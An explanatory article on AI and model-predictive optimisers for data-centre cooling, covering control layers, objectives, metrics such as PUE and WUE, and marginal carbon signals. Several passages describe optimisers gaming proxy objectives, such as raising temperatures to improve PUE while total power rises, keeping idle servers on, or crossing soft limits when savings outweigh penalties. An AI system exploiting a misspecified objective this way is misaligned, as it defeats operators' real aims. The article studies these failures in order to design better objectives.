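# Setting objectives and limits for AI that runs physical infrastructure: cost, availability, safety, energy and carbon

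## What an infrastructure optimiser does and what people want from it

An infrastructure optimiser is software that chooses operating settings for physical equipment by searching for those that score best on a stated goal. In a data centre, it may choose the temperature of the cooling water. In a chemical plant, it may choose reactor temperatures and feed rates to get more product from less fuel without overloading the vessels. On a power grid, it may help decide how much power each line carries. The International Energy Agency estimates in *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* that AI could free up to 175 GW of extra capacity in existing lines. On the roads, it may set how long each traffic light stays green, which shortens the wait on one street but lengthens it on another.

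Data-centre cooling is among the best documented of these cases, and it uses a lot of electricity. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts cooling at roughly 30 to 40% of a typical data centre's energy use, though the most efficient sites need far less.

### From server to outside air

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. Fans inside the server pull cool air from a "cold aisle" in front of the rack and blow hot air into a "hot aisle" behind it. Air-cooling units draw in the hot air, pass it over coils full of cold water and blow it back into the cold aisle. The warmed water flows to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine that moves the heat from this chilled-water loop into a second loop of condenser water. Pumps send the condenser water to a cooling tower outdoors, where fans blow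 air past it, some of it evaporates, and the heat passes into the atmosphere. In cold weather the tower can often provide all the cooling with the chiller's compressor off, which engineers call free cooling.

General-purpose data centres still usually use air cooling, according to Data Center Frontier's *Tech Explainer*. Dense racks of AI chips often use liquid instead. A coolant distribution unit pumps liquid through plates mounted on the chips and transfers the heat to the building's water. The rest of the cooling chain is much the same as with air cooling.

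A change at one end of the chain affects the other. When the servers get busier, water returns to the chiller warmer, and the chiller's controller raises the compressor's output to keep the outgoing water at its target temperature. That puts more heat into the condenser loop, so the tower's controller speeds up the tower fans. If the load keeps rising, the running chillers eventually can't hold the target temperature and another one has to start.

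ASHRAE's *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes this sequence and its two levels of control. At the lower level, each local loop keeps one measurement, such as a water temperature, at a target value called a setpoint by moving a valve or changing a motor's speed. Most of these loops are PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers, which base their corrections on the current error, the error accumulated over time and its rate of change. At the upper level, a supervisory controller selects the setpoints and which machines run.

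| Stage | What happens to the heat | What a supervisory optimiser may set | What the fast local loop adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Fans move it from chips to air | Usually nothing | Server fan speed |
| Air-cooling unit | Air gives it to chilled water | Temperature of the air leaving the unit, air pressure in the aisles | Fan speed, water valve |
| Chilled-water pumps | Water carries it to the chiller | Pressure difference in the loop, number of pumps | Pump speed |
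| Chiller | Refrigerant moves it to condenser water | Chilled-water temperature, number of chillers | Compressor output |
| Cooling tower | Evaporation gives it to outside air | Condenser-water temperature, number of towers | Tower fan speed |

The settings an optimiser may change vary widely between plants. In one of the commercial buildings that Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, it had twelve, including the chilled water temperature, from 40 to 52°F (about 4 to 11°C), and the number of chillers running, from zero to three. *Co-Design Optimization for Data Center Cooling System via Digital Twin* (2026) describes the cooling plant of the Frontier supercomputer, where the supervisory controller sets only total water flow, between 50 and 450 kg per second, and supply temperature, between 10 and 35°C. Zhan and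 colleagues let their optimiser set fan speeds and valve positions directly, which local control loops would otherwise do. In a room with 11 air-cooling units, it must choose 22 values every few minutes.

Where the local loops stay in place, they limit how often the supervisor can usefully intervene. ASHRAE advises waiting longer between setpoint changes than a loop takes to settle, because otherwise the loop starts to oscillate.

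Interlocks sit beneath both levels. An interlock is an independent protective device that stops or overrides equipment when it reaches a physical limit. Chillers commonly have one that shuts off the compressor if the water inside gets close to freezing, whatever setpoint the supervisor sends. In Luo and colleagues' buildings, the management system also checked each incoming action and could alter it before passing it on. This check is useful but not quite an interlock, because it runs in the same system that carries out the commands.

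An optimiser is useful here because saving power at one stage can use more at another. Cooling the condenser water further takes more power for the tower fans but less for the chiller's compressor. The setting with the lowest total power depends on the weather, the load and the number of machines running, and Luo and colleagues found that the buildings' existing rules handled this trade-off only coarsely.

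### Three ways of choosing a setting

An optimiser repeatedly reads the sensors, predicts what various settings would do, chooses one and sends it to the plant. Google's autonomous cooling system repeats this cycle every five minutes, according to DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Four terms from machine learning describe the cycle. The state is the set of readings at a given moment, and the action is the set of settings the controller sends in response. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. The reward is a score for each step, and a learning controller is trained to maximise it over time.

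The oldest and still the most common policy is a set of fixed rules. An engineer wrote them years ago from predictions of how the system would behave, and the software only applies them. One widely used rule is called "trim and respond", and *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooled data centres, uses a version of it as the baseline. Every two to five minutes, the rule raises the coolant temperature setpoint slightly to save energy. If servers have sent requests for more cooling, it lowers the setpoint by 0.3°C per request. The setpoint always stays between 18°C and 30°C. An operator can read such a rule in a minute and know what it will do, but the rule doesn't account for tomorrow's weather or the cooling tower's power draw.

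Model predictive control (MPC) uses an explicit mathematical model of the plant to make its predictions. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes an MPC system on a Google server floor with many dozens of air-cooling units. The team varied the fan speeds and valve positions at random within safe ranges for three hours, then fitted a simple linear model to the readings. Every 30 seconds, the controller uses this model to search for the sequence of fan speeds and valve positions with the lowest predicted penalty over a short horizon. The penalty is a weighted sum of how far temperatures and air pressures stray from their targets and how hard the fans and valves work. The controller carries out only the first move of the sequence, then reads the sensors and plans again. New readings keep correcting the forecast, which limits the harm from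 errors in the model.

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the reward to improve a policy from experience. Luo and colleagues' reward was the negative of the energy that the chiller plant used in each five-minute step. Zhan and colleagues' reward subtracts points for fan speed (cubed, because fan power rises with the cube of speed), valve opening and warm air in the cold aisles. The penalty for warm air climbs smoothly as the temperature approaches and passes a threshold. The formula doesn't forbid crossing the threshold, so a policy could cross it whenever the energy saved was worth more points than the heat penalty. The controller broke no limit in 2,000 hours of live experiments, which suggests that the penalty was high enough for those conditions.

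The two learning-based approaches overlap. Lazic and colleagues call their MPC system reinforcement learning because it learns its model from data.

### Five aims and how they collide

The people who own, use or live near a plant mostly care about five things. Energy is the electricity and fuel the plant consumes. Cost is the money needed to run it. Availability is the share of time the service runs as promised. Safety is freedom from injury to people and from serious damage to equipment or surroundings. Carbon is the greenhouse gas the plant's energy use puts into the air.

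For an electric cooling plant with no storage, minimising energy and minimising cost are nearly the same aim, because the setting that draws the least power at any given moment is also the cheapest. ASHRAE points out that storage changes this. A building with an ice tank can freeze water at night, when electricity is cheap, and melt it the next afternoon instead of running the chillers. Making ice requires colder refrigerant than chilling water does, so each unit of cooling usually takes more electricity, and the building can use more energy even as its bill falls. ASHRAE's method for saving the most energy leaves prices out of the calculation.

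Saving energy also eats into availability. The warmer the air that servers breathe, the less work the chillers do. Van Geet and Sickinger (2024), in *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design*, give a recommended range of 18 to 27°C and, for the strictest of the four classes of equipment they list, an allowable range of 15 to 32°C. The gap between 27 and 32°C is tempting. But manufacturers test the allowable range only to see that the equipment functions, and make no promise about how reliably it will go on functioning. (The energy saving is also smaller than it looks. Air at 91°F instead of 77°F can make server fans spin 30% faster, and 1.3 cubed is about 2.2, so the fans' power more than doubles. In most cases the cooling plant still saves more than the fans lose.)

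Operators often overcool data centres to guard against overheating. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells RL controllers for liquid-cooled AI data centres, says that PID loops there react three to five minutes late to a jump in computing load, so operators run the coolant colder than necessary. This extra cooling costs the most when electricity is expensive. Tomorrow's World Today's *New AI Software Could Cut Data Center Cooling Costs By 25%* reports that researchers at Penn State simulated a data centre in Houston and proposed adjusting cooling targets to weather and electricity prices. Letting a room warm up during a price spike saves money but puts availability at greater risk, because it leaves less time to react if a pump fails.

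Cutting carbon can also conflict with cutting cost. On a grid with a lot of solar power and a tariff that is cheapest at night, an ice tank that freezes at 2 a.m. saves money but may draw on gas or coal plants. Electricity is cleaner at noon but more expensive, so an optimiser that minimises the bill will always freeze the tank at night.

Safety and availability are the two objectives that people most often confuse. An emergency power-off button shows how they differ, because it protects people by causing an outage. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* describes a server room with a button at each exit door. Pressing any of them cuts all power in the room, and under the instructions, they are only for a present danger. They exist largely so that firefighters can cut the power quickly.

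The button can also stop the service when nobody is in danger. On the night of 29 August 2021 somebody pressed one at the New York subway's control centre, probably by accident, since the plastic guard over it was missing. Part of the centre lost power for 84 minutes, which affected more than 80 trains, according to the Associated Press' *NYC subway breakdown blamed on power off button being hit*. Passengers on two of the stuck trains climbed down and walked along the tracks, so the loss of service itself put people in danger. Rules for such buttons have to protect both safety and availability. Tarleton State University's *PE-10*, a security standard, calls for a shutoff that authorised staff can easily reach and that nobody else can set off.

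Much of the cooling literature uses "safety" for any temperature limit, which blurs the distinction between loss of service, damage to equipment and danger to people. A slightly overheated chip slows itself down, which is a loss of service. Only more serious overheating damages equipment, and even that rarely endangers people.

### Writing the aims down

An optimiser can pursue these aims only once somebody has put them into a form that software can compute. An objective is a quantity that the optimiser tries to make as large or as small as possible. A constraint, or limit, is a condition that the chosen settings must meet. It is hard if the settings may never break it, and soft if breaking it only incurs a penalty. People often can't measure what they care about quickly enough, or at all, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. On Google's server floor, for example,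 the operators cared about the temperature in front of the servers, but that responds slowly and depends on several cooling units at once, so the local loops controlled the temperature of the air leaving each unit instead.

The optimiser works on the written version and nothing else. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) shows how short that version can be. At each moment, the task is to find the water flow *m* and supply temperature *T*<sub>sp</sub> that give

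$$\min_{m,\,T_{\text{sp}}} P_{\text{total}}(m, T_{\text{sp}})$$

subject to

$$T_{\text{ret},i} \le T_{\text{limit}}, \qquad m_{\min} \le m \le m_{\max}, \qquad T_{\text{sp,min}} \le T_{\text{sp}} \le T_{\text{sp,max}}$$

The optimiser must minimise total power while keeping the returning water in each of three loops below a temperature limit and both settings within their ranges. The solutions meet these requirements, but a plant could not safely follow them because the formulas contain no term for how fast a setting may change. Flow and temperature can stay within their ranges and still change sharply from one step to the next. This risks pressure shocks in the pipes (water hammer) and sudden thermal stress on equipment, and it requires the pump drives to change speed faster than they can.

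In this case the researchers deliberately left the limit out because they wanted an upper bound on the possible savings. Lazic and colleagues included it, capping how far each fan and valve could move in one step because large jumps may wear out the hardware. Limits that no one has thought of are the problem. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a particular situation, but that it was very difficult to list every such situation in advance in mathematical form, which the managers had never had to do before.

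Operators had not needed to write down some limits because conventional controllers seldom take a plant into unfamiliar conditions. On Google's server floor, the local control loops had kept conditions within such a narrow band that the historical records were too uniform to build a good model from. Within that band, a missing limit does no harm. But an optimiser searches the whole range that its constraints allow, and if the objective rewards doing so, it will take the plant into conditions that operators have never seen and have set no limits for.

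## Choosing a measure for energy, water and cost

What an optimiser looks for depends on the number it has to improve. For data-centre energy, that number is usually power usage effectiveness (PUE), which the Green Grid, an industry group, introduced in 2007:

$$\text{PUE} = \frac{\text{total facility energy}}{\text{computing-equipment energy}}$$

A site where every kilowatt-hour went into servers, storage and network equipment would have a PUE of 1.0. Chillers, pumps, tower fans, lighting and losses in the power supply raise it. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), the Uptime Institute's annual poll of operators, gives an average of 1.52, so a typical site uses about half a kilowatt-hour on overhead for each one it uses on computing. The average was 2.50 in 2007 and 1.65 in 2014, and has fallen only slowly since. PUE is popular because almost every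 operator already has both readings. In the survey, 79% of operators collect it, while 53% track water use and 37% track how busy their servers are.

Donnellan and colleagues also list trade-offs that PUE doesn't capture. A site can cut its electricity use by using more water, and a warmer setpoint can make the computing equipment less efficient. The second omission is a serious problem for a cooling optimiser, because temperature setpoints are what it changes. The optimiser does otherwise match the use they recommend for PUE, which is following one site over time rather than comparing a handful of different ones.

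### Better PUE, more electricity

PUE counts the power of the servers' own fans as computing energy. Suppose a site's computing equipment draws 1,000 kW, including 50 kW for the server fans, and overhead adds another 300 kW. The optimiser raises the supply air temperature, which cuts the cooling plant's draw by 40 kW but makes the server fans spin 30% faster to keep the chips cool. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so the fans now draw about 110 kW.

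| Power (kW) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other electronics | 950 | 950 |
| Server fans | 50 | 110 |
| All computing equipment | 1,000 | 1,060 |
| Overhead | 300 | 260 |
| Whole site | 1,300 | 1,320 |
| PUE | 1.30 | 1.25 |

PUE has improved by 0.05, but the site draws 20 kW more, or about 175,000 kWh a year. With the same 40 kW saving in cooling, the site's power draw would have stayed the same if the fans had sped up by only about 22%.

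A little algebra shows how far PUE can mislead. Write *O* for overhead and *I* for computing power, so that PUE is 1 + *O*/*I*. If warmer air adds Δ*I* to computing power and changes overhead by Δ*O*, then PUE improves while total power rises whenever

$$-\Delta I < \Delta O < \frac{O}{I}\,\Delta I$$

With 60 kW of extra fan power, PUE falls while the site's total power rises if the change in overhead is between a 60 kW cut and an 18 kW increase. For example, PUE would still go down if the cooling plant drew 17 kW more than before and the whole site drew 77 kW more.

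PUE can also get worse when energy use falls. If the operator switches off idle servers and saves 100 kW while overhead stays at 300 kW, PUE rises from 1.30 to 1.33. *Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Dynamic Management of Computing and Cooling Energy* (2023) makes this point about any saving in computing that leaves cooling unchanged. An optimiser that managed both computing and cooling, with PUE as its objective, could get a better score by leaving idle servers on.

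How warm the supply air can be depends on the servers. Tradat, Khalili and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison and Evaluation of Different Monitoring Methods in a Data Center Environment*, ran 242 servers at 75% load in an enclosed cold aisle and raised the supply air from 64 to 78°F (18 to 26°C) in small steps. The fans in an HP model ran at the same speed throughout. Those in one Dell model sped up by about 4% once the air passed 70°F (21°C), and those in another by about 8% beyond 72°F (22°C). By the cube law, an 8% increase in fan speed takes about 26% more fan power. If fans account for 5% of a server's power, as in the example above, this raises the server's total power by only 1.3%, which savings at the chiller may well offset.

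Even the temperature reading depends on the sensor. In the same aisle, readings from the servers' built-in inlet sensors differed by up to 11°F, while readings from separate sensors mounted in front of the servers differed by at most 2°F. The built-in sensors tend to read too warm because heat from the server reaches them, so a controller that relies on them will overcool the room. In one case, Tradat and colleagues found that control based on the separate sensors saved 20% more energy.

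Upsite, which sells airflow-management products, reports in its blog post *Cooling Efficiency Algorithms* that early tests elsewhere suggested total operating cost starts to rise at about 77 to 80°F (25 to 27°C). Those tests included neither chilled-water plants nor free-cooling equipment, so they missed much of what warmer air can save and probably put that threshold too low. *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use*, from the US government's Energy Star programme, gives a harsher example in which an operator raises the temperature from 79 to 84°F (26 to 29°C) and saves 10% of the cooling energy, but the computing equipment uses 20% more. PUE improves even though total energy rises by 8%. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the 20% increase is far steeper than the fan speeds in Tradat and colleagues' aisle would suggest, though their air never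 got that warm.

Besides the extra fan power, hot chips leak more current, so they use more electricity for the same calculations. Jon Summers of Research Institutes of Sweden told DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, that much of the claimed benefit of hotter air may be an artefact of PUE. *Experimental Analysis of Server Fan Control Strategies* reports wind-tunnel tests to find the server temperature that best balances leakage against fan power. When the researchers applied the results to a data centre that cools with outside air, the manufacturer's fan control already gave the lowest energy use. They also confirmed that lowering PUE can raise total consumption.

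Liquid cooling removes most of the fans, but the chips still leak more current as they get warmer. In *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026) modelled liquid-cooled AI servers in 57 cities, using measurements of how much power the chips drew during a training job. With evaporative cooling, the water temperature that minimised total energy was 31°C in Hong Kong but only 21°C in San Francisco. San Francisco's air is cool enough for free cooling most of the time, so warmer water saves little there and the extra leakage soon outweighs the saving. The cooling plant's share of PUE keeps falling beyond both temperatures, so an optimiser that minimised PUE in San Francisco would raise the water temperature past 21°C and use more electricity. The figures are for current chips, and better cold plates may shrink the effect.

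A fixed temperature rule has a similar weakness, because the right temperature for one type of server may be wrong for another. The Netherlands requires supply air of at least 27°C, according to Hopwood's *Top 3 Myths about Data Center Operating Temperatures*, a post from the data-centre company Equinix. Equinix says its warmer rooms there save energy, and they may well do so. But the fans on two of Tradat and colleagues' server types had already sped up well below 27°C.

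One fix is to count server fans as overhead. In the worked example, the ratio then rises from 1.37 (1,300/950) to 1.39 (1,320/950), as it should, because total power has risen. However, the denominator would still include leakage. An optimiser that controls only the cooling, and can't change how much computing the site does, can minimise the site's total power, including the servers, instead of using a ratio.

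### Trading water for electricity

Evaporation is a cheap way to get rid of heat. Each litre of water that evaporates carries away about 0.7 kWh, and in dry weather a cooling tower can bring water below the temperature of the outside air. A dry cooler, which is essentially a large radiator with fans, can't do that. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) puts the saving from evaporation at 25 to 35% of peak cooling power in summer, and *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), which draws on industry disclosures, gives 10 to 35%. PUE includes the saving but not the water. Its counterpart for water is water usage effectiveness (WUE), in litres per kilowatt-hour:

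$$\text{WUE} = \frac{\text{water use on site}}{\text{computing-equipment energy}}$$

Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, points out that "water use" can mean two things. Some operators count all the water that enters the site, while others count only what the site consumes, which is the intake minus whatever returns to a sewer or river. Cooling towers regularly drain some of their water to remove minerals, so the same tower has a higher WUE by intake than by consumption. Neither version includes the water that power plants use to generate the site's electricity. WUE, like PUE, is divided by computing energy. An idle server barely changes WUE because it adds heat, and therefore evaporation, in roughly the same proportion as computing energy.

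Electricity generation can use a lot of water. *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid* (Alston, Love and Haider, 2026) modelled a year at a Michigan site with 200 MW of computing equipment and worked out which power plants would respond to its demand.

| Cooling system | Electricity (TWh) | Water on site (million m³) | Water at power plants (million m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
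| Water-cooled chiller | 3.08 | 6.45 | 4.48 |
| Air-cooled chiller | 4.06 | 0.21 | 5.91 |
| Hybrid of outside air and water-cooled chiller | 2.76 | 3.20 | 3.98 |

The air-cooled chiller's WUE is 97% better than the water-cooled chiller's, or 44% better when the power plants' water is included. But it needs 32% more electricity, or about 157 kWh extra for every cubic metre of water it saves on site. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how scarce water is near the site and near the power plants. The 157 kWh figure is probably too high for a well-run site, because Alston and colleagues took both chillers' figures from the inefficient end of the published ranges. The hybrid uses less electricity and water than the water-cooled chiller, but they used figures from the favourable end of those ranges for the times it ran on outside air.

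Operators can also change water use without replacing any equipment. Some coolers run dry in cold weather and start spraying water when the outdoor air reaches a chosen temperature. When Zhang and colleagues raised that threshold from 1°C to 20°C, median WUE in their model fell from 1.21 to 0.37 litres per kWh, and at 30°C it was 0.03. Saving water doesn't always take more electricity. Dry coolers had the lower PUE in about three-quarters of the combinations of climate and water temperature that Zhang and colleagues modelled, though many of those combinations use water well above 30°C, which some servers can't tolerate. The evaporative systems ran their spray pumps continuously, while the dry coolers' fans could slow down a lot when the liquid was much warmer than the air. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* describes a 24-month trial at a US national laboratory in which a hybrid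 system cut WUE from 1.27 to 0.70 without hurting energy performance.

Annual averages don't show when water is used. Evaporative cooling uses the most water on the hottest days, when supplies are likely to be short, but it also reduces the load on the grid most on those days. Masanet notes that studies of data-centre water use have rarely estimated peak WUE.

Some control changes save both energy and water. In 2024, Meta reported on a reinforcement-learning trial begun in 2021 at one of its data-centre regions. The buildings draw in outside air and mist it with water when it is too hot or too dry. The learned policy controlled only how much air the supply fans push into the server area. The team trained it in a physics-based simulator, where the software started from real past readings, tried different airflows, predicted the results and used the best-scoring choices to update the policy.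 Over the next couple of years, supply-fan energy fell by 20% on average and water use by 4%, and the company said it was extending the method to its other existing sites.

Energy and water use fell together because both depend on how much air the building treats. The cube law may explain why the water saving was much smaller. A 20% cut in fan energy requires only about 7% less air, and less air saves water only when the misting is on. The 20% applies only to the supply fans, not to all cooling or the whole site. Meta gives no figure for the servers' own fans, which may use more power when the building supplies less air. The team required the simulated cold aisle to stay within temperature or pressure limits, which should curb that effect.

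### The cheapest hour and the most efficient one

An electricity bill charges for the energy used in each hour at that hour's price, and many commercial tariffs add a charge for the highest power draw of the month. At a site with an ice tank, minimizing the bill, energy use and emissions can each require a different schedule. Suppose the site must remove 1,000 kWh of heat at 6 p.m. The numbers below are invented but plausible for a grid with a lot of solar power.

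| When the plant runs | Electricity (kWh) | Price per kWh | Cost | Carbon per kWh (kg) | Carbon (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 p.m., no storage | 300 | $0.30 | $90 | 0.50 | 150 |
| 2 a.m., making ice | 360 | $0.08 | $29 | 0.45 | 162 |
| Noon, making ice | 400 | $0.15 | $60 | 0.20 | 80 |

An optimiser that minimises energy will run the chillers at 6 p.m., one that minimises cost will make ice at 2 a.m., and one that minimises carbon will make ice at noon. The cheapest schedule has the highest emissions, although the figures in the carbon column also depend on the method used to attribute the grid's emissions to a single user.

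Cheap electricity sometimes coincides with efficient cooling, because chillers work better in cool night air. *Electricity Price-Aware Scheduling of Data Center Cooling* (Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each kilowatt-hour removes 5 kWh of heat when it is 15°C outside but only 2.5 kWh at 40°C. On that scale, removing 1,000 kWh of heat takes 222 kWh of electricity on a 20°C night and 333 kWh on a 35°C afternoon. Chilling a tank of water at night could therefore use no more electricity than cooling on demand in the afternoon, even if the tank lost up to a third of its cold in between. Ice has less of an advantage because making it takes more electricity than chilling water.

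Their own controller uses no tank. It cools the building early, so that the air, the concrete floor and the equipment store the cold. Each hour it decides how many of four chillers to run, and the cost of that hour is

$$\text{cost} = e\,\pi + \lambda_{\text{over}}\,v_{\text{over}} + \lambda_{\text{under}}\,v_{\text{under}}$$

Here *e* is the electricity used, *π* is its price, and each *v* is how many degrees the room ends up above 27°C or below 18°C. Each *λ* is the penalty in dollars per degree. Khojaste and colleagues simulated the summers from 2011 to 2024 with New England electricity prices. Their controller consistently cost less to run than a rule that cooled only enough to keep the room at or below 27°C, and less than another that switched cooling off at fixed peak hours.

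However, the formula shares PUE's failure to account for server fans, even though it doesn't include PUE. In the model, the heat from the computers depends on the number of active processor cores, not on room temperature, so running at 27°C appears to cost nothing extra. The controller therefore keeps the room warm except when it is cooling ahead of a price rise.

The Penn State simulation of a Houston data centre also includes earnings in the objective. The site mines Bitcoin, earning new coins by using its computers to solve mathematical puzzles. Viswanathan Ganesh, Wangda Zuo and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent in a simulated copy of the site. The agent considers the weather, the electricity price and the price of Bitcoin, and must keep each cooling component within its operating range. Cooling energy fell by over 24% and mining profit rose by more than 8%, according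 to Tkacik's report for the university, *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers* (2026). Zuo estimates that cooling uses about 40% of a data centre's electricity. At that share, the saving would be roughly 10% of the site's total use.

Zuo contrasts the method with fixed cooling targets, which waste both energy and money, so a controller that responds to conditions could save some of each. But the most profitable schedule may not use the least energy, because using more electricity can be profitable when Bitcoin is expensive. Zuo has co-founded a company around the technology, which has a deal to install the software at a data centre in Harrisburg. Measurements from that site would be better evidence than a simulation.

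A lower bill can also reflect a cut in service. *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (2026) models 11 Texas sites that move computing jobs to cheaper times and places. The sites spend less on electricity, but their combined peak demand is 29 to 30% higher than without price-chasing because they move jobs into the same cheap hours. Some of the saving may come from doing less work, since the price-chasing schedule has to complete only 95% of the requested computing and may finish it up to a day later, while the schedule it is compared with completes all of it.

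### Testing a measure before using it

Before an optimiser goes live, engineers can test whether a measure can improve while the aim behind it gets worse. They take each setting that the software controls, push it to both ends of its range in a model of the plant, and compare the measure with a direct total, such as kilowatt-hours for the whole site. PUE fails when they raise the air temperature far enough. Total site energy passes the temperature test, but it fails if the optimiser can delay or drop computing jobs, because the easiest way to save energy is to do less work. Energy per completed job fixes this, but it requires records of useful work, and few operators even track how busy their servers are.

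Engineers can also test a measure by checking what it leaves out. They can draw a boundary around everything the formula includes, then trace the heat, water, power and money that cross it. In Luo and colleagues' commercial buildings, for example, the reward covered only the chiller plant's energy. Warmer chilled water reduces the plant's energy use, but it can make the fans that blow air through the building use more electricity, which the reward didn't count.

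The boundary also includes the period measured. Yearly WUE can improve while water use in the driest month rises. An optimiser that minimises one day's electricity bill will leave the ice tank empty at midnight, because leftover ice doesn't reduce that day's bill.

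## Choosing a carbon signal

A site that runs on grid electricity causes most of its emissions at power stations, where it can't meter them. An objective to minimise carbon therefore has to specify whose emissions count and what to compare them with. One option, which accountants call an attributional measure, is to divide the grid's actual emissions in each hour among everyone who used electricity in that hour, and minimise the site's share. The other, a consequential measure, is to compare the whole grid's emissions with what they would have been if the site had acted differently, and minimise the difference.

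The choice of signal can reverse the ranking of the ice-tank schedules in the previous section. Making ice at noon looked cleanest because the noon figure was 0.20 kg of CO<sub>2</sub> per kWh. Suppose that figure was the grid's average, low because of solar power, and that every solar farm was already selling all it could produce. Extra electricity at noon would then come from another source, such as a gas plant that emits 0.40 kg per kWh. If the same plant also supplies the extra electricity at 2 a.m. and 6 p.m., cooling on demand at 6 p.m. causes 120 kg of emissions, making ice at 2 a.m. causes 144 kg and making it at noon causes 160 kg. Noon is now the worst option because, when one plant supplies the extra electricity at all hours, the schedule that uses the least electricity is the cleanest. But if the grid has more solar power at noon than it can use, making ice at that hour causes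 almost no emissions.

### Four carbon signals

A carbon signal is an emission rate that an optimiser multiplies by electricity use. The usual unit is tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub> per megawatt-hour (t/MWh), which is the same as kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The simplest signal is average carbon intensity:

$$a_h = \frac{\text{grid emissions in hour } h}{\text{grid generation in hour } h}$$

If every consumer multiplies its electricity use by the grid's average emissions rate, *a*<sub>h</sub>, the results add up to the grid's total emissions. But the average includes nuclear plants and wind farms that would generate the same amount of electricity even if the site used more.

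Marginal carbon intensity is the change in grid emissions *E* for a small change in demand *D*:

$$m_h = \frac{dE_h}{dD_h}$$

In the simplest case, the marginal emission rate equals the emission rate of the marginal plant, the one that adjusts its output to balance supply and demand.

Which plant adjusts also depends on where demand changes, because transmission lines can carry only so much. Lindberg, Lesieutre and Roald (2020), in *The Environmental Potential of Hyper-Scale Data Centers*, show how to calculate a separate rate for each node, or connection point, of the grid. Every few minutes the grid operator works out the cheapest output for each plant that meets demand at every node without overloading a line. After a small change in demand, plants and lines that were at their limits stay there, and the remaining plants make up the difference. Solving the equations for that adjustment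 gives *b*<sub>ki</sub>, the change in plant *k*'s output for each extra megawatt at node *i*. If plant *k* emits *g*<sub>k</sub> tonnes per MWh, the locational marginal intensity is

$$\lambda_i = \sum_k g_k\,b_{ki}$$

The marginal emissions rate at a node can be negative when extra demand there relieves a congested transmission line and lets a cleaner plant replace a dirtier one elsewhere.

Marginal rates, with or without location, hold only for changes small enough to leave the same plants responding. For larger changes, Shi and Yan (2026), in *One number per hour is not enough*, use what they call directional carbon intensity. If *E*<sub>h</sub>(*P*) is the grid's emissions when a site draws *P* megawatts, then the intensities of an increase and a decrease of Δ megawatts are

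$$CI_h^{\uparrow}(\Delta) = \frac{E_h(P+\Delta) - E_h(P)}{\Delta}, \qquad CI_h^{\downarrow}(\Delta) = \frac{E_h(P) - E_h(P-\Delta)}{\Delta}$$

As Δ shrinks towards zero, each of these approaches the marginal rate in its own direction.

### A large load on the PJM grid

Shi and Yan calculated these rates for PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, whose territory includes the data-centre cluster in northern Virginia. At 9 a.m. on 20 January 2025, the marginal plant in their model was a coal unit emitting 0.96 t/MWh. It had only 47.5 MW of spare capacity. If a data centre had raised its load by 100 MW, the other 52.5 MW would have come from the next-cheapest plant, a gas unit emitting 0.40 t/MWh. The increase would have caused

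$$\frac{47.5 \times 0.96 + 52.5 \times 0.40}{100} \approx 0.67 \text{ t/MWh}$$

With unrounded rates the figure is 0.66, so the marginal signal overstates the emissions by 45%. The signal would have been exactly right for a 100 MW cut in the same hour, because only the coal unit would have reduced its output. An optimiser would therefore have had the correct number for deciding whether to move load out of that hour, but not for deciding whether to move load into it.

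This hour was chosen because its error was typical of hours with errors above 10%. At 100 MW, most hours have smaller errors. The study covers every hour of 2025 and changes in load from 50 MW to 1 GW. For each hour, the model takes the fossil-fuel units that were actually running, out of a fleet of about 700, ranks them by cost and loads the cheapest first. It keeps nuclear, wind, solar and hydro output at recorded levels.

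| Increase in load | Share of hours in which the marginal signal is off by more than 10%, by month |
|---|---|
| 50 MW | 7–12% |
| 100 MW | 15–21% |
| 300 MW | 28–50% |
| 1 GW | 60–83%, except July (42%) |

The errors are largest in winter, when a 1 GW increase is met almost entirely by coal units at about 0.90 t/MWh and efficient gas units at about 0.38 t/MWh. The rate changes sharply with each switch between the two. In July, older or simpler gas units with rates in between meet more of the increase, so the changes are smaller.

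A fixed correction factor would not help, because the sign of the error depends on whether the next plant is cleaner or dirtier. The error also mostly averages out over a month. At 100 MW, the carbon intensities of an increase and a decrease differ by more than 10% in 26 to 38% of hours, but their monthly averages never differ by more than 0.025 t/MWh. Checking the marginal signal against monthly totals would therefore make it look accurate despite the hourly errors.

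Shi and Yan also compared the emissions caused by an increase in electricity use with the emissions a company would report for it using the regional average. In January, a steady 100 MW increase caused an average of 0.65 t/MWh, while the regional average was 0.35 t/MWh. Depending on the month, other consumers would report 47 to 59% of the emissions, because the increase slightly raises the regional average for everyone on the grid.

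The main weakness is that the model has no transmission network, so any plant in PJM can respond to a data centre in Virginia, even if the lines between them are full. As a result, coal is the marginal fuel in 45 to 49% of the model's hours in January and July, compared with 21 to 28% of intervals in the five-minute signal that PJM publishes for a node in Ashburn, Virginia. Shi and Yan expect a network to make the marginal signal's errors more frequent, because full lines add more points at which the responding plant changes, but they haven't shown this. The model's accounting gap may well be too large. Applying the fleet's typical emission rates to PJM's published fuel shares for January gives a marginal rate of roughly 0.5 t/MWh. The gap would then be about 30%, which is still a lot to leave out of an estimate of the emissions a decision caused.

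### Sending work to the cleaner region

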